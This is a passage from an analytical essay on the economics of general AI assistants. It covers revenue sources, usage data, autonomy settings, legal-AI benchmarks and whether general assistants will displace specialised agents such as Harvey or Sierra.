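Claude's developer, Anthropic, nevertheless earns billions of dollars, mostly from businesses. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says businesses provide roughly 80% of its revenue. OpenAI said earlier in 2026 that businesses provided just over 40% of its own revenue, and it expected that share to reach half by the end of the year. The number of people who use an assistant is therefore a poor guide to what buyers pay for.

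### Mostly advice, information and writing

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of what people ask assistants to do, used software to classify a large sample of consumer conversations up to mid-2025. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of the conversations. Over the previous year, the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%.

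About half of the messages to ChatGPT asked a question, and 40% asked it to produce something, such as an email or a plan. The second group isn't evidence of demand for autonomy, because users normally read an email before sending it. About two thirds of writing requests asked for changes to text the user had supplied, which are also easy to check.

These figures mainly show how people used ChatGPT before assistants could do much on their own. More recently, MediaPost reported that over 60% of American AI users say they use the tools for work, and that Emarketer expects the share to rise. This is consistent with the older study, because someone who asks for one work email and ten recipes uses AI for work even though most of their messages are not about work.

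### Why breadth sells

A single subscription can cover many tasks that rarely come up. Someone with 100 kinds of small task, each of which comes up twice a year, would save almost 17 hours a year if an assistant saved five minutes each time. At $30 an hour, that time is worth $500, while a subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year. But each kind of task is worth only $5 a year, which is too little to make anyone look for a separate product or pay for one.

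Breadth also helps the seller when customers want different things. Suppose an office worker would pay $15 a month for help with letters and $5 for help with travel plans, while a retired traveller would pay the reverse. A company that sells the two services separately does best by charging $15 for each, and earns $30 because each customer buys only one. If it sells them together, it can charge each customer $20 and earn $40.

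The provider of a general assistant doesn't need to know in advance what people will use it for. A vendor of support agents has to learn a shop's returns policy before its agent can answer customers, but someone who wants a letter to their landlord explains the problem in the message and asks for another draft if the first is too rude. Because users provide the instructions and check the results themselves, the provider doesn't have to pay for that work.

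Information is harder to check than a letter, because people usually ask for it when they don't know the answer. If an assistant says two medicines are safe to take together, the user can't tell at a glance whether that's right. Many users probably don't check such answers. Assistants may therefore seem cheap to supervise partly because the user, not the provider, usually suffers from the mistakes. A company that relied on the same answer would have more reason to pay for a check.

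### What Anthropic's accounts reveal

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to list the company's shares on Nasdaq, shows in unusual detail what businesses spend. A Chinese-language analysis of the filing, 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, gives the company's split between customers who pay for the computing they use and those who pay for a subscription.

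| Period | Usage-based revenue | Subscription revenue | Subscriptions as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $3.80 billion | $0.79 billion | 17% |
| First half of 2026 | $13.06 billion | $3.22 billion | 20% |

Anthropic's subscription revenue comes from the Pro and Max plans for individuals and the Team and Enterprise plans for organisations, so individual subscriptions brought in less than a fifth of the company's total revenue, and perhaps much less. Anthropic does not report the two groups separately.

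Usage-based revenue does not measure demand for general assistants either, because some of it comes from companies that build their own products on Anthropic's general models, and those products may be very narrow. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) gives the example of a retailer's customer service bot.

Claude Enterprise figures are closer to what firms pay for an assistant. In the third quarter of 2026, Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 a month. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, or up to roughly $1,500 a month.

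This compares the average of one group with the heaviest spenders in another, so it does not mean that a typical programmer spends 20 times as much as a typical office worker. In a group of 100 Claude Code users, the five heaviest spend $7,500 between them, or $75 for each of the 100. If office workers average exactly $75, the average Claude Code user must spend at least as much, even if the other 95 spend nothing. The average for all 100 is about $146 if those 95 spend $75 each, and $550 if they spend $500 each.

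Based on these figures, the true ratio of the averages could be two or seven. The comparison also leaves out the heaviest spenders among office workers.

Some employers will pay around $18,000 a year for one person's use of AI. Some of that spending may be wasteful, but an employer who saw no benefit could limit it. Ordinary office use is cheap, since $75 a month would pay for less than two hours of work by an employee who costs $40 an hour. The Danish workers who reported saving about 3% of their time would save nearly five hours in a 160-hour month, so an assistant can be worth its price without finishing any job alone.

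It is less clear that the heavy spenders are paying for autonomy. Claude Code works for longer without help than a chat assistant, and longer runs use more computing. But programmers are also highly paid, and they can check much of the work with tests. Any of these differences could raise spending. A better comparison would be between people in the same job who use the same model, where some are allowed to let it run alone and others are not.

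### From answering to acting

Assistants have begun to act for their users by connecting to other software. For example, ChatGPT can now design slides in Canva or order groceries through Instacart. Ordering groceries needs more autonomy than suggesting a recipe, because placing the order spends the user's money.

Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. Cowork reads a user's files, operates programs on their computer and carries out multi-step tasks, much as Claude Code does for programmers, but without showing any code. Someone with a folder of receipts could ask for an expenses spreadsheet and get the finished file instead of instructions for making one.

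In its filing, Anthropic says that people adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. That suggests real interest, but Anthropic was far smaller when it released Claude Code in February 2025. Between September 2025 and September 2026 alone, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to over 11,900. A product offered to many more customers could grow faster even if each of them wanted it less.

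On 16 September 2026, Anthropic began to merge Cowork with its chat product. *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant* (Nolan, 2026) describes the merger as part of a push to build a "superapp", a single app for many purposes. Users previously had to choose between asking a question in chat and handing over a task in Cowork. Now they type a request, and Claude determines whether to reply with an answer, write a document or start a job that runs for an hour (Vonk, 2026, *Cowork and chat become one Claude*).

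The merger therefore means the model must now decide how much work a request calls for. If someone asks why sales fell in March, Claude could answer from a table in the conversation or spend an hour going through their files. Going through the files may produce a better answer, but it costs more and gives the user more to check.

The user still controls permissions. Vonk reports that each conversation has an Auto and a Manual setting, with Manual as the default. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* says that Claude will do the work and the user will keep "the final say". So the merger made long tasks available to ordinary subscribers, but it did not remove approvals for everyone.

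According to 华尔街见闻, the filing divides AI products into three generations: chatbots, then copilots that help inside a single program, then "virtual collaborators" that accept a goal and work towards it for a long time. In this account, autonomy, generality and task length all increase together, a view that benefits the company because it sells the third generation. But Cowork's default setting shows that a very general product can take on long tasks and still keep autonomy low.

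### How many people hand over whole tasks?

Probably only a small minority of ChatGPT's users delegated tasks to an agent in the first half of 2026. OpenAI reported just over two million weekly users of Codex when ChatGPT had 900 million, or about one for every 450. By June, still fewer than 1% of individual users used it. Codex is only one way to delegate, so these figures miss people who use ChatGPT's other agent features. They also predate the most recent models.

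No comparable figure exists for Claude. 华尔街见闻 notes that Anthropic's filing gives no counts of daily or monthly users, or of subscribers. Cowork's fast adoption therefore doesn't show whether, say, a tenth or a hundredth of Claude's users delegate whole tasks.

Programming is still the most common work that people delegate, as far as anyone has measured, though writing and data analysis make up a growing share. Rijo points out that the "non-technical teams" in Anthropic's filing include marketing departments, which use Claude for research, writing and tasks that involve several programs.

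Providers hope people will use assistants for many more tasks. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI suggests using the model to fill in online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar and install software. These suggestions are evidence of what the company wants to sell, but not of how many people have tried any of them.

In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated that Astra completes 72.6% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and takes roughly 40 minutes on each. The older GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Few people would watch a screen for 40 minutes, so a user who delegates such a task is likely to do something else and judge the result afterwards.

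Checking the assistant's work can take a long time. If it updates 200 customer records and the user spends 15 seconds on each, checking them all takes 50 minutes. As with contracts, checking only a sample could easily miss a rare error. A chat reply rarely creates this problem because it changes nothing until the user acts on it.

Repeated tasks also carry the risk that the assistant will change. In its filing, Anthropic warns customers about false outputs, changing usage limits and retired models. A person who asks Claude a different question each day may hardly notice a new model, but a firm that has Claude prepare the same report every Monday has to test the report again. If the firm no longer reads the report, it may not notice the change.

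### Can an employer leave the work unsupervised?

Epoch AI's tests of AI models on its own work offer some of the best evidence on this question. The October round had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Unlike most benchmarks, the tests required the models to find the relevant background and use several tools. Staff judged the results by the standard they apply to people.

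Epoch researcher Anson Ho had tried to automate his own job in February, but the AI failed every task, according to Hong and colleagues. Ho still expected AI to be able to do at least some of those tasks by the end of the decade.

By November the models still fell short of Epoch's standard on every task, but some came much closer than others. Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so an employer could not have predicted the 17-point gap from that index.

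An AI that scores 82% can still save a lot of labour. If an employee takes ten hours to write a report, and checking the AI's version takes two hours and repairing it takes three, the employer saves half the time. But it gets that saving only if it keeps someone who can recognise the errors. If nobody checks the report, the employer saves all ten hours but publishes work it would not have accepted from its own staff.

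The models' weaknesses would also make it hard to replace that person with another AI system. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so an AI reviewer with the same preference could approve reports that need changing.

Epoch's standard is high, and a less demanding buyer might be satisfied sooner. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On the Remote Labor Index, where work passes if a reasonable client would accept it, Fable 5.2 passed 41.3% of the time. But employers usually check a contractor's work too, so matching a contractor doesn't make it safe to leave a model's work unchecked.

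Epoch is also a single research organisation with a small set of tasks, most of which require judgement. The results are weak evidence about filling in forms or sorting receipts, where an assistant may already be reliable enough to work alone. They are more relevant to professional work that a firm would publish or use to make a decision. For such work, the evidence supports giving assistants longer tasks but not removing the final check.

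### Did users ask for this autonomy?

The best evidence that customers want general assistants to do long tasks comes from businesses that pay by usage. A long task costs them more than a short answer, so they have a reason to stop if the result isn't worth the money. Anthropic also says it has too little computing power to meet demand, according to 华尔街见闻, so it has less need to persuade reluctant customers to use more.

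But Anthropic also gains when its customers delegate more. The analyst in Morningstar's interview explains that agents with more steps use more tokens, the small units of text that providers charge for, which raises Anthropic's revenue. This gives the company a reason to promote autonomous products whether or not customers asked for them.

Anthropic says, however, that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, so the company is not simply maximising what each task costs. Customers then have to buy about two thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same amount. If they do, lower prices will have increased delegation without any change in how much customers value it.

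With individual subscribers, by contrast, the provider has an immediate incentive to discourage long tasks. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 300 questions that each use two cents of computing, the provider spends $6. If the subscriber also hands over ten long tasks at $2 each, the provider spends $26 and loses money. Yet Anthropic offered the merged product to Pro and Max subscribers first.

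One possible reason is that individuals help sell Claude to their employers. Anthropic's filing describes developers and other professionals who start using Claude themselves and then persuade their organisations to buy it. The company records the computing used by free users as a sales and marketing expense. A subscriber who gets a good spreadsheet from Cowork at home could be worth much more to Anthropic if they then bring Claude to work. Heavy users may also move to a more expensive plan when they reach their usage limits.

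Advertising could have the opposite effect, because adverts need someone to look at them. A provider that depends on them may prefer a long conversation to an agent that finishes the job while the user is away. OpenAI's advertising pilot was earning at a rate of more than $100 million a year within six weeks, but that was only about 12 cents a year for each user who did not subscribe, still too little for this to matter much.

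It is harder to tell what subscribers want for themselves. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, more people wanted help with everyday tasks than wanted to hand them over. Subscribers' use of the merged product doesn't show what they would pay for its autonomy, because the autonomy is bundled with the product's other features.

Anthropic's staged release could provide better evidence. Vonk notes that two accounts on the same plan could get the merged product on different days, with no setting for users to turn on. If the order was random, Anthropic could compare accounts that had the product with accounts still waiting for it. If those with the product ran more long tasks, that would show that some delegation happens because the product made it easier. The share of users who then switched from Manual to Auto would indicate how many wanted fewer approvals.

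Prices may eventually make it clearer what people value in general assistants. The analyst in Morningstar's interview expects pay-per-use pricing to replace subscriptions. Individuals would then have to decide, as businesses already do, whether an hour of an assistant's unsupervised work is worth a few dollars.

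## Will general assistants displace specialised agents?

A company that already pays for Claude or ChatGPT has to decide whether to buy a specialised product as well, such as a support agent or a legal research tool. If the assistant does the same work nearly as well, the specialised product may not be worth its price, and the market could end up with a few very general systems. Two writers made predictions about this long before companies faced the choice. They were mostly writing about different things, though their predictions seem to conflict.

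### Two early predictions

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* divides AI systems into tools, which advise people, and agents, which act by themselves. It predicts that agents will win because a person who approves each action slows everything down. If an AI needs a minute to prepare a trade and a person needs another minute to approve it, dropping the approval doubles the speed. If a better AI prepares the trade in six seconds, dropping the approval makes the process 11 times as fast. The owner therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI improves, and may eventually do so even if the AI is worse in other respects.

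Gwern's example is a form of chess in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the computer suggested. From around 2007, teams increasingly lost because of the human's mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what data to collect and how long to work on a problem. An agent can behave like a tool by only giving advice, so it should never do worse. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, but expects the commercial pressure to continue.

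The argument from speed is more convincing for trading than for law. A law firm gains little if a contract is ready at noon instead of one o'clock, and it could lose a lot from an error. Buyers' choices so far fit this pattern, as support departments have dropped approvals for routine requests while law firms have kept the final review.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that buyers have little practical reason to want one agent that can do everything. They value particular services, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no single service needs every ability. When buyers want a new service, AI can help develop it. Together, such services could eventually cover everything a general agent could do, and people could test, reuse and replace each one separately.

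Drexler does not object to agents whose jobs are limited. He also thinks somebody will probably build a fully general agent anyway, because so many people want to. He allows for a service that coordinates all the others and gives users a single interface to them. Customers might find that hard to distinguish from a general assistant.

Gwern's prediction is about autonomy and Drexler's is about generality, so both could be right. A refund agent that works unsupervised fits both predictions, while a chatbot that only gives advice, but on any subject, fits neither very well. An assistant that did any kind of work unsupervised and displaced narrower products would support Gwern's prediction and count against Drexler's.

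Gwern claims that an agent can always act as a tool. Similarly, a general assistant can always ignore its other abilities and do one job. Among products, this ensures that the assistant does at least as well as a specialist only if it can use the same data, reach the same systems and get the same permissions.

### Legal products against ChatGPT

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) is one of the few public tests to compare specialised products and a general assistant on the same work. In July 2025, Vals AI put 200 questions about American law to three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers, who could use any resource except generative AI. Law firms contributed the questions and reference answers, and at least two lawyers or law librarians marked each response without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality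 of the sources for 40%, and clarity and readiness to share for 10%.

The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was right 80% of the time, the same as the average for the legal products, and was more accurate than they were on five of the ten types of question. The legal products scored an average of six points higher on sources, but sources made up 40% of the score, so this added only 2.4 points overall. With 200 questions, chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

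ChatGPT gave better sources on questions that needed the latest information, because it searches the web by default, while legal products often search only their own databases. It was also the only participant whose scores didn't fall on questions about the law of more than one jurisdiction. The lawyers did better than the AI products on four types of question, mostly those that required judgement or an understanding of context.

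The test left out much of what a specialised product is supposed to add. Vals AI asked each product a single question with no follow-up and did not use the workflows that vendors build for particular kinds of work. A law firm choosing between ChatGPT and a legal product would want to know about those workflows too.

Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the biggest companies were also missing. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and a vendor that expected to lose to ChatGPT had good reason not to take part. This could make specialised products look better than they are. But some of the absent companies own the largest legal databases, so they might have had a bigger advantage on sources.

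An earlier Vals AI report, from February 2025, did include some of the leaders. Vals AI tested Harvey, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, Vincent AI and Oliver on seven tasks, such as summarising documents and marking up contracts (Artificial Lawyer, *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). LexisNexis took part at first but withdrew from those tasks. The October report was a follow-up that covered only research (LawSites, 2025). The first report had no general assistant, so neither compared Harvey with ChatGPT.

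General chatbots used to be much worse at this work. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported that in one of its early studies they invented material in 58% to 82% of legal queries. A later study found that specialised research tools did so in at least one query in six. Because these figures come from separate studies, the comparison is rough. But by July 2025 ChatGPT had caught up on accuracy. In the trial with law students described earlier, a general model also raised productivity about as much as a specialised product did.

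All these products now run on newer models, so the scores are out of date. The specialised agents' advantage in sources may last longer, because a better model does not give a general assistant access to a private database.

### What does a specialised product add?

The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession essay on Harvey considers the company's less exciting work its most important. Harvey built isolated computing environments, administrator controls and links to firms' own systems, and it kept each client's files separate. The essay disagrees with people who dismiss Harvey as an overpriced "wrapper", a thin layer of software around somebody else's model, though its writers admit they have never used the product.

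A firm that advises two rival bidders for the same company, for example, must stop an agent working for one from reading the other's files. The firm has to decide who may see what, and software has to enforce that decision, so a better model doesn't solve the problem. The essay quotes an investor who says, "Nobody gets fired for buying Harvey." That is partly about blame, since a manager who chose a less trusted product might have to answer for any leak.

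General assistants can acquire many of the things that specialised agents have. On 12 May 2026, Anthropic launched Claude for Legal, which has 12 plugins for different practice areas and 20 connectors to other software, according to Activant Capital's *Legal AI* (2026). The connectors let Claude work with document systems such as iManage, with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database, and even with Harvey.

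| What the product adds | How easily could a general assistant match it? |
|---|---|
| Data | Easily, if the owner sells access |
| Integrations | Fairly easily for common software, less so for a firm's own systems |
| Permissions | Possible, but each customer has to set them up and test them |
| Accountability | Hard, because a promise covering any kind of work is difficult to price |

The last row follows from the earlier point that errors are easier to price when the work is predictable. But legal vendors take on little of the risk of errors, since they leave final responsibility to the lawyer. Accountability therefore protects support agents from competition with general assistants more than it protects legal products.

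Specialised agents may also benefit from more experience. Drexler points out that software agents, unlike people, can pool what they learn. A thousand copies of an agent need human advice on an unusual request only once, because they can all use the answer. A vendor whose agent handles refunds for hundreds of shops may therefore find and fix more refund problems than the vendor of a general assistant that seldom handles them. This works only if customers let the vendor learn from their data, which law firms have good reason to refuse.

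Even a small advantage can justify a specialised product if its users' time is expensive enough. Legora earns about $1,400 a year per user. If it saves a lawyer five minutes a week more than a general assistant would, the lawyer gains almost four hours over 46 working weeks, worth about $1,530 at $400 an hour. For a clerk who costs $30 an hour, the same saving is worth $115 a year. Specialised tools that people operate themselves should therefore last longest in well-paid professions. Automated support agents can also survive in lower-paid work because they handle whole conversations that staff would otherwise have to handle.

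### Does an agent with every tool take over?

An experiment suggests that more tools don't always make an agent more competitive. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a small market in which agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. All the agents ran on the same language model and differed only in their written instructions, fixed bids, money and, in some tests, the tools they could use.

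At each step, the highest bidder among the agents that rated themselves suited to the situation took control. It paid its bid to the agent that had acted just before it and collected any reward its action earned. For example, one agent might bid $3 and find the right company filing, and a second might bid $5 and use the filing to answer the question, for a reward of $10. The first agent would gain $5 − $3 = $2, and the second would gain $10 − $5 = $5. The first agent profits without answering the question because the second pays to continue from where it stopped.

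Agents also paid rent. Those that ran out of money disappeared, and successful ones produced new agents with slightly different instructions. In a test on financial questions, where each agent had one of four tools, the market averaged 52.5% over repeated runs, while a single agent with all four tools scored 45%. The market's average fell to 26% when Qi and colleagues stopped it from replacing failed agents with new kinds.

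Qi and colleagues then added a generalist with all four tools to see whether it would take over. The number of generalists rose briefly around the 11th and 12th training tasks, then fell back to one for the rest of training. Two kinds of specialist, one using a database of company filings and the other a web search tool, grew to between five and eight agents each. They found that the specialists had developed precise rules for their own part of the work, while the generalist had accumulated broad, diluted instructions.

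The result suggests that a general system cannot always match a narrow one, even when both use the same underlying model. Each added responsibility made the generalist's instructions longer and less precise, which hurt its performance.

Its bearing on real markets is limited, though. The agents trained on only 30 tasks and could change their instructions but not the model. Every question was about company finances, so the generalist was general only in its tools, and being able to do other kinds of work would not have helped it. A business that needs help with contracts, spreadsheets and travel has much more reason to pay for a generalist.

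The artificial market also had no sales staff, liability or switching costs. Each new agent automatically bid slightly more than its competitors, which guaranteed it a first chance, whereas a new vendor in a real market often has to spend heavily to get one. No customer had to learn to use several products, and avoiding that is one of the main reasons to prefer a single assistant.

Commercial assistants can also avoid some of the dilution by loading instructions only when a task needs them. Anthropic's plugins do something like this by giving Claude instructions for legal or sales work. If this works well, a general assistant could be almost as precise as a specialist on each task, at least where a few pages of instructions are enough.

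### Each side moves into the other's market

Specialised vendors are broadening their products. Cursor, which began as a coding tool, was developing a general work agent called Sand by July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Cursor Prepares Workplace Agent to Challenge Claude Cowork* (2026). Sand would answer emails and organise spreadsheets as well as do engineering work, which would help Cursor reach business users who don't write software. But Cursor had not decided whether to release it, and its plans could change after SpaceX's $60 billion takeover of the company, announced in June.

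Coding products can broaden more easily than most, because writing and running programs is useful for many other kinds of work. Harvey has also grown from an assistant into a platform, but its customers are still mostly lawyers.

Sierra has moved well beyond support requests and now charges for results such as originating a loan, paying an insurance claim or signing up a driver. The company is much broader, but each agent may still be narrow, because the buyer sets its goals and limits. A bank's loan agent, for example, doesn't need to handle insurance claims.

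Sierra also sells Ghostwriter, an AI system that builds, tests and improves other agents. This is close to Drexler's idea of a service that develops new services. Sierra now lets Ghostwriter work alongside a customer's staff in the workplace apps Slack and Teams.

If products like Ghostwriter work well, they could weaken one of the best arguments for general assistants. In the earlier example, a firm spent $500,000 on an agent that saved $4 per form, so it needed 125,000 forms to recover the cost. If an AI builder cut the cost to $5,000, the firm would need only 1,250. A broker with 5,000 forms a year would recover the money in three months instead of 25 years. Rare tasks could have their own agents too, although somebody would still have to check and insure each one.

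Makers of general assistants have added products for particular professions. On 30 January 2026, Anthropic announced 11 plugins for Claude Cowork. Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* describes one for legal work, including reviewing contracts and sorting confidentiality agreements. Others covered sales, marketing and data analysis.

### What did the share falls of February 2026 show?

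Investors reacted sharply the following Tuesday, 3 February. Thomson Reuters fell by nearly 18% during the day, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed After Anthropic Debuts Claude Legal* gives that day's falls as 16% for Thomson Reuters, 14% for RELX, which owns LexisNexis, and 13% for Wolters Kluwer. According to Goodman, LegalZoom lost nearly 20%, and DocuSign, Salesforce and Adobe lost 7% to 11%.

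These falls reflected investors' expectations and could have happened without any customers leaving. A company's shares would fall 16% if investors suddenly saw a 32% chance that it would lose half its value. It is also hard to know how much of the fall the plugins caused, because shares in the sector were already falling and worries about AI had weighed on the legal publishers since the summer of 2025.

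Artificial Lawyer's *Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational* (2026) argued that investors had little reason to sell shares in the owners of legal data over a set of plugins. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* explains the fall in share price better. It says the threat was less to Thomson Reuters' legal database than to its software for automating legal work, which the company was counting on for growth. A plugin that can imitate a procedure for reviewing contracts still can't recreate a collection of court decisions and commentary.

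Anthropic's later products fit that distinction. Three months after the falls, Claude for Legal connected to Westlaw instead of trying to replace it, and also to CoCounsel, one of the products investors had reason to worry about. Thomson Reuters might earn money each time a customer uses Claude, but could also lose its direct relationship with that customer.

The smaller legal companies have kept growing. The research firm Sacra estimates in *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world* (Asplund) that Legora reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue in April 2026. That figure had passed $200 million by the autumn, doubling in the months after Anthropic entered the market. Legora might have grown faster without the competition, and large customers often sign contracts for a year or more. Still, lawyers didn't abandon specialised products as soon as a general one offered similar features.

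### When assistants deal with agents

A third possibility is that both kinds of product survive because they work for different people. Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025), in *The Agentic Economy*, imagine that each consumer has an assistant agent, each business has service agents, and these agents deal with one another directly. For example, someone looking for a new tax adviser could have their assistant explain their finances to each firm.

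Most agents in 2025 did not work this way. Some, such as Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, served a single company and were designed to talk to a person. Others were meant to do everything for the user by clicking through websites made for people. Rothschild and colleagues think both kinds are limited. A catering firm's website may have only a basic contact form, so even an excellent assistant can't use it to arrange a complicated menu. Businesses that depend on advertising may also block agents, because agents don't look at adverts.

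A business has a reason to keep its own agent however capable general assistants become, because its interests can conflict with its customers'. If a customer wants a $200 refund and the shop's limit is $100, one agent can't properly both argue for the customer and apply the shop's policy. The shop's agent might run on the same general model as the customer's assistant, but it would need different instructions and permissions.

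*Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that Sierra, Meta and several other companies announced a shared standard on 6 October 2026, intended to make it easier for customers' personal agents to deal with companies. Shopify, Stripe and Walmart are among the partners. At present, a company can usually either block a customer's agent or let it log in as the customer and do anything the customer can.

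The Personal Agent Protocol offers choices between these extremes. A hotel could let any agent search for rooms, let it see reservations only after the user signs in, and require the user's approval before it books. To return a jacket, a customer's assistant finds the shop's agent through a file on the shop's website and asks it about the return. When the shop needs to see the order, the customer signs in on the shop's own page and chooses whether the assistant may only view the account or also change it.

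The Personal Agent Protocol is growing quickly but is not yet very useful. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a Korean guide to the first full version, reports that more than 100 companies had joined as design partners by November. Every Shopify store automatically publishes the file the protocol requires, and Meta's assistant, Muse, looks for it on each site it visits. But the files of three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury, checked on 17 November, used an earlier version that doesn't work with the new one. Payments tied to a user's approval were only planned. Stripe and Shopify also support a rival standard run by Visa, so companies may have to maintain both.

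Rothschild and colleagues warn that large providers could create "walled gardens", in which an assistant deals only with businesses the provider has approved. This might protect users from fraud, but the provider could charge businesses for access, much as app stores do. General assistants would then have a lot of power over specialised agents without replacing them.

Even an open system could take work away from support agents. The protocol lets a company offer an ordinary software interface instead of an agent. If the customer's assistant can understand the complaint and fill in the details, simple code can check the date, apply the $100 limit and issue the refund. A shop that pays Fin $0.99 for each of 76,000 resolved conversations a year would save about $30,000 annually if assistants settled 40% of them this way at almost no cost. The shop's own agent would still be useful for customers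 without an assistant and for requests the fixed rules don't cover.

### General models, narrower products

The evidence mostly favours general models. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT was as accurate as products built for lawyers, and most of the production teams interviewed in 2025 used off-the-shelf models with no further training. Legora grew by building on general models, while Harvey at first gave existing models extra training for legal work. Sacra's *Harvey shifts to workflow orchestration* says general reasoning models then began to beat Harvey's custom model on legal tasks, and Harvey's value moved to the system around the model. Sacra is an outside analyst, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the other findings.

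Fin's support model and OpenAI's Astra for Law are exceptions. Their results suggest that extra training can still help with a particular kind of work. But a company that trains its own model has to keep doing so, because the next general model may outperform the one it has. This is easier to afford for a task like customer support, where the company handles millions of similar cases and can measure the results.

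Drexler's prediction about AI services has held up better than his description of their parts. In 2019 he described researchers building narrow systems for vision, speech and planning and combining them into broader ones. Developers have since found it cheaper to start with one broad model and restrict it. However, he also argued that a system can draw on wide knowledge while doing a limited task, which fairly describes a general model inside a refund agent.

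The evidence suggests that general and specialised products will coexist. General assistants are most likely to displace products that add little more than instructions, especially for work that varies from day to day. A tool that only turns meeting notes into emails, for example, would be easy to replace. Specialised products are safer when they hold data that others can't easily get, control access to sensitive systems, or deal with customers on a business's behalf. Products that deal with customers in this way should survive even if general assistants improve greatly.

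Coding is the least stable case, because its products are turning into general assistants. A company that buys Claude Code for its programmers may find that its marketing department can use the same agent, which gives the company less reason to buy a separate marketing product. In this market, the specialised agent and the general assistant may become one product with different settings for different jobs.

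General assistants could also reduce what specialised vendors can charge without taking their customers. Suppose a legal product saves a lawyer 110 hours a year and a general assistant would save 80. At $400 an hour, the firm should pay up to $12,000 more per lawyer each year for the legal product than for the assistant. If the assistant improves enough to save 105 hours, that limit falls to $2,000, even though the legal product works as well as before. Competition from general assistants may therefore lower the prices firms pay for Harvey and Legora well before it reduces the number of firms that buy them.
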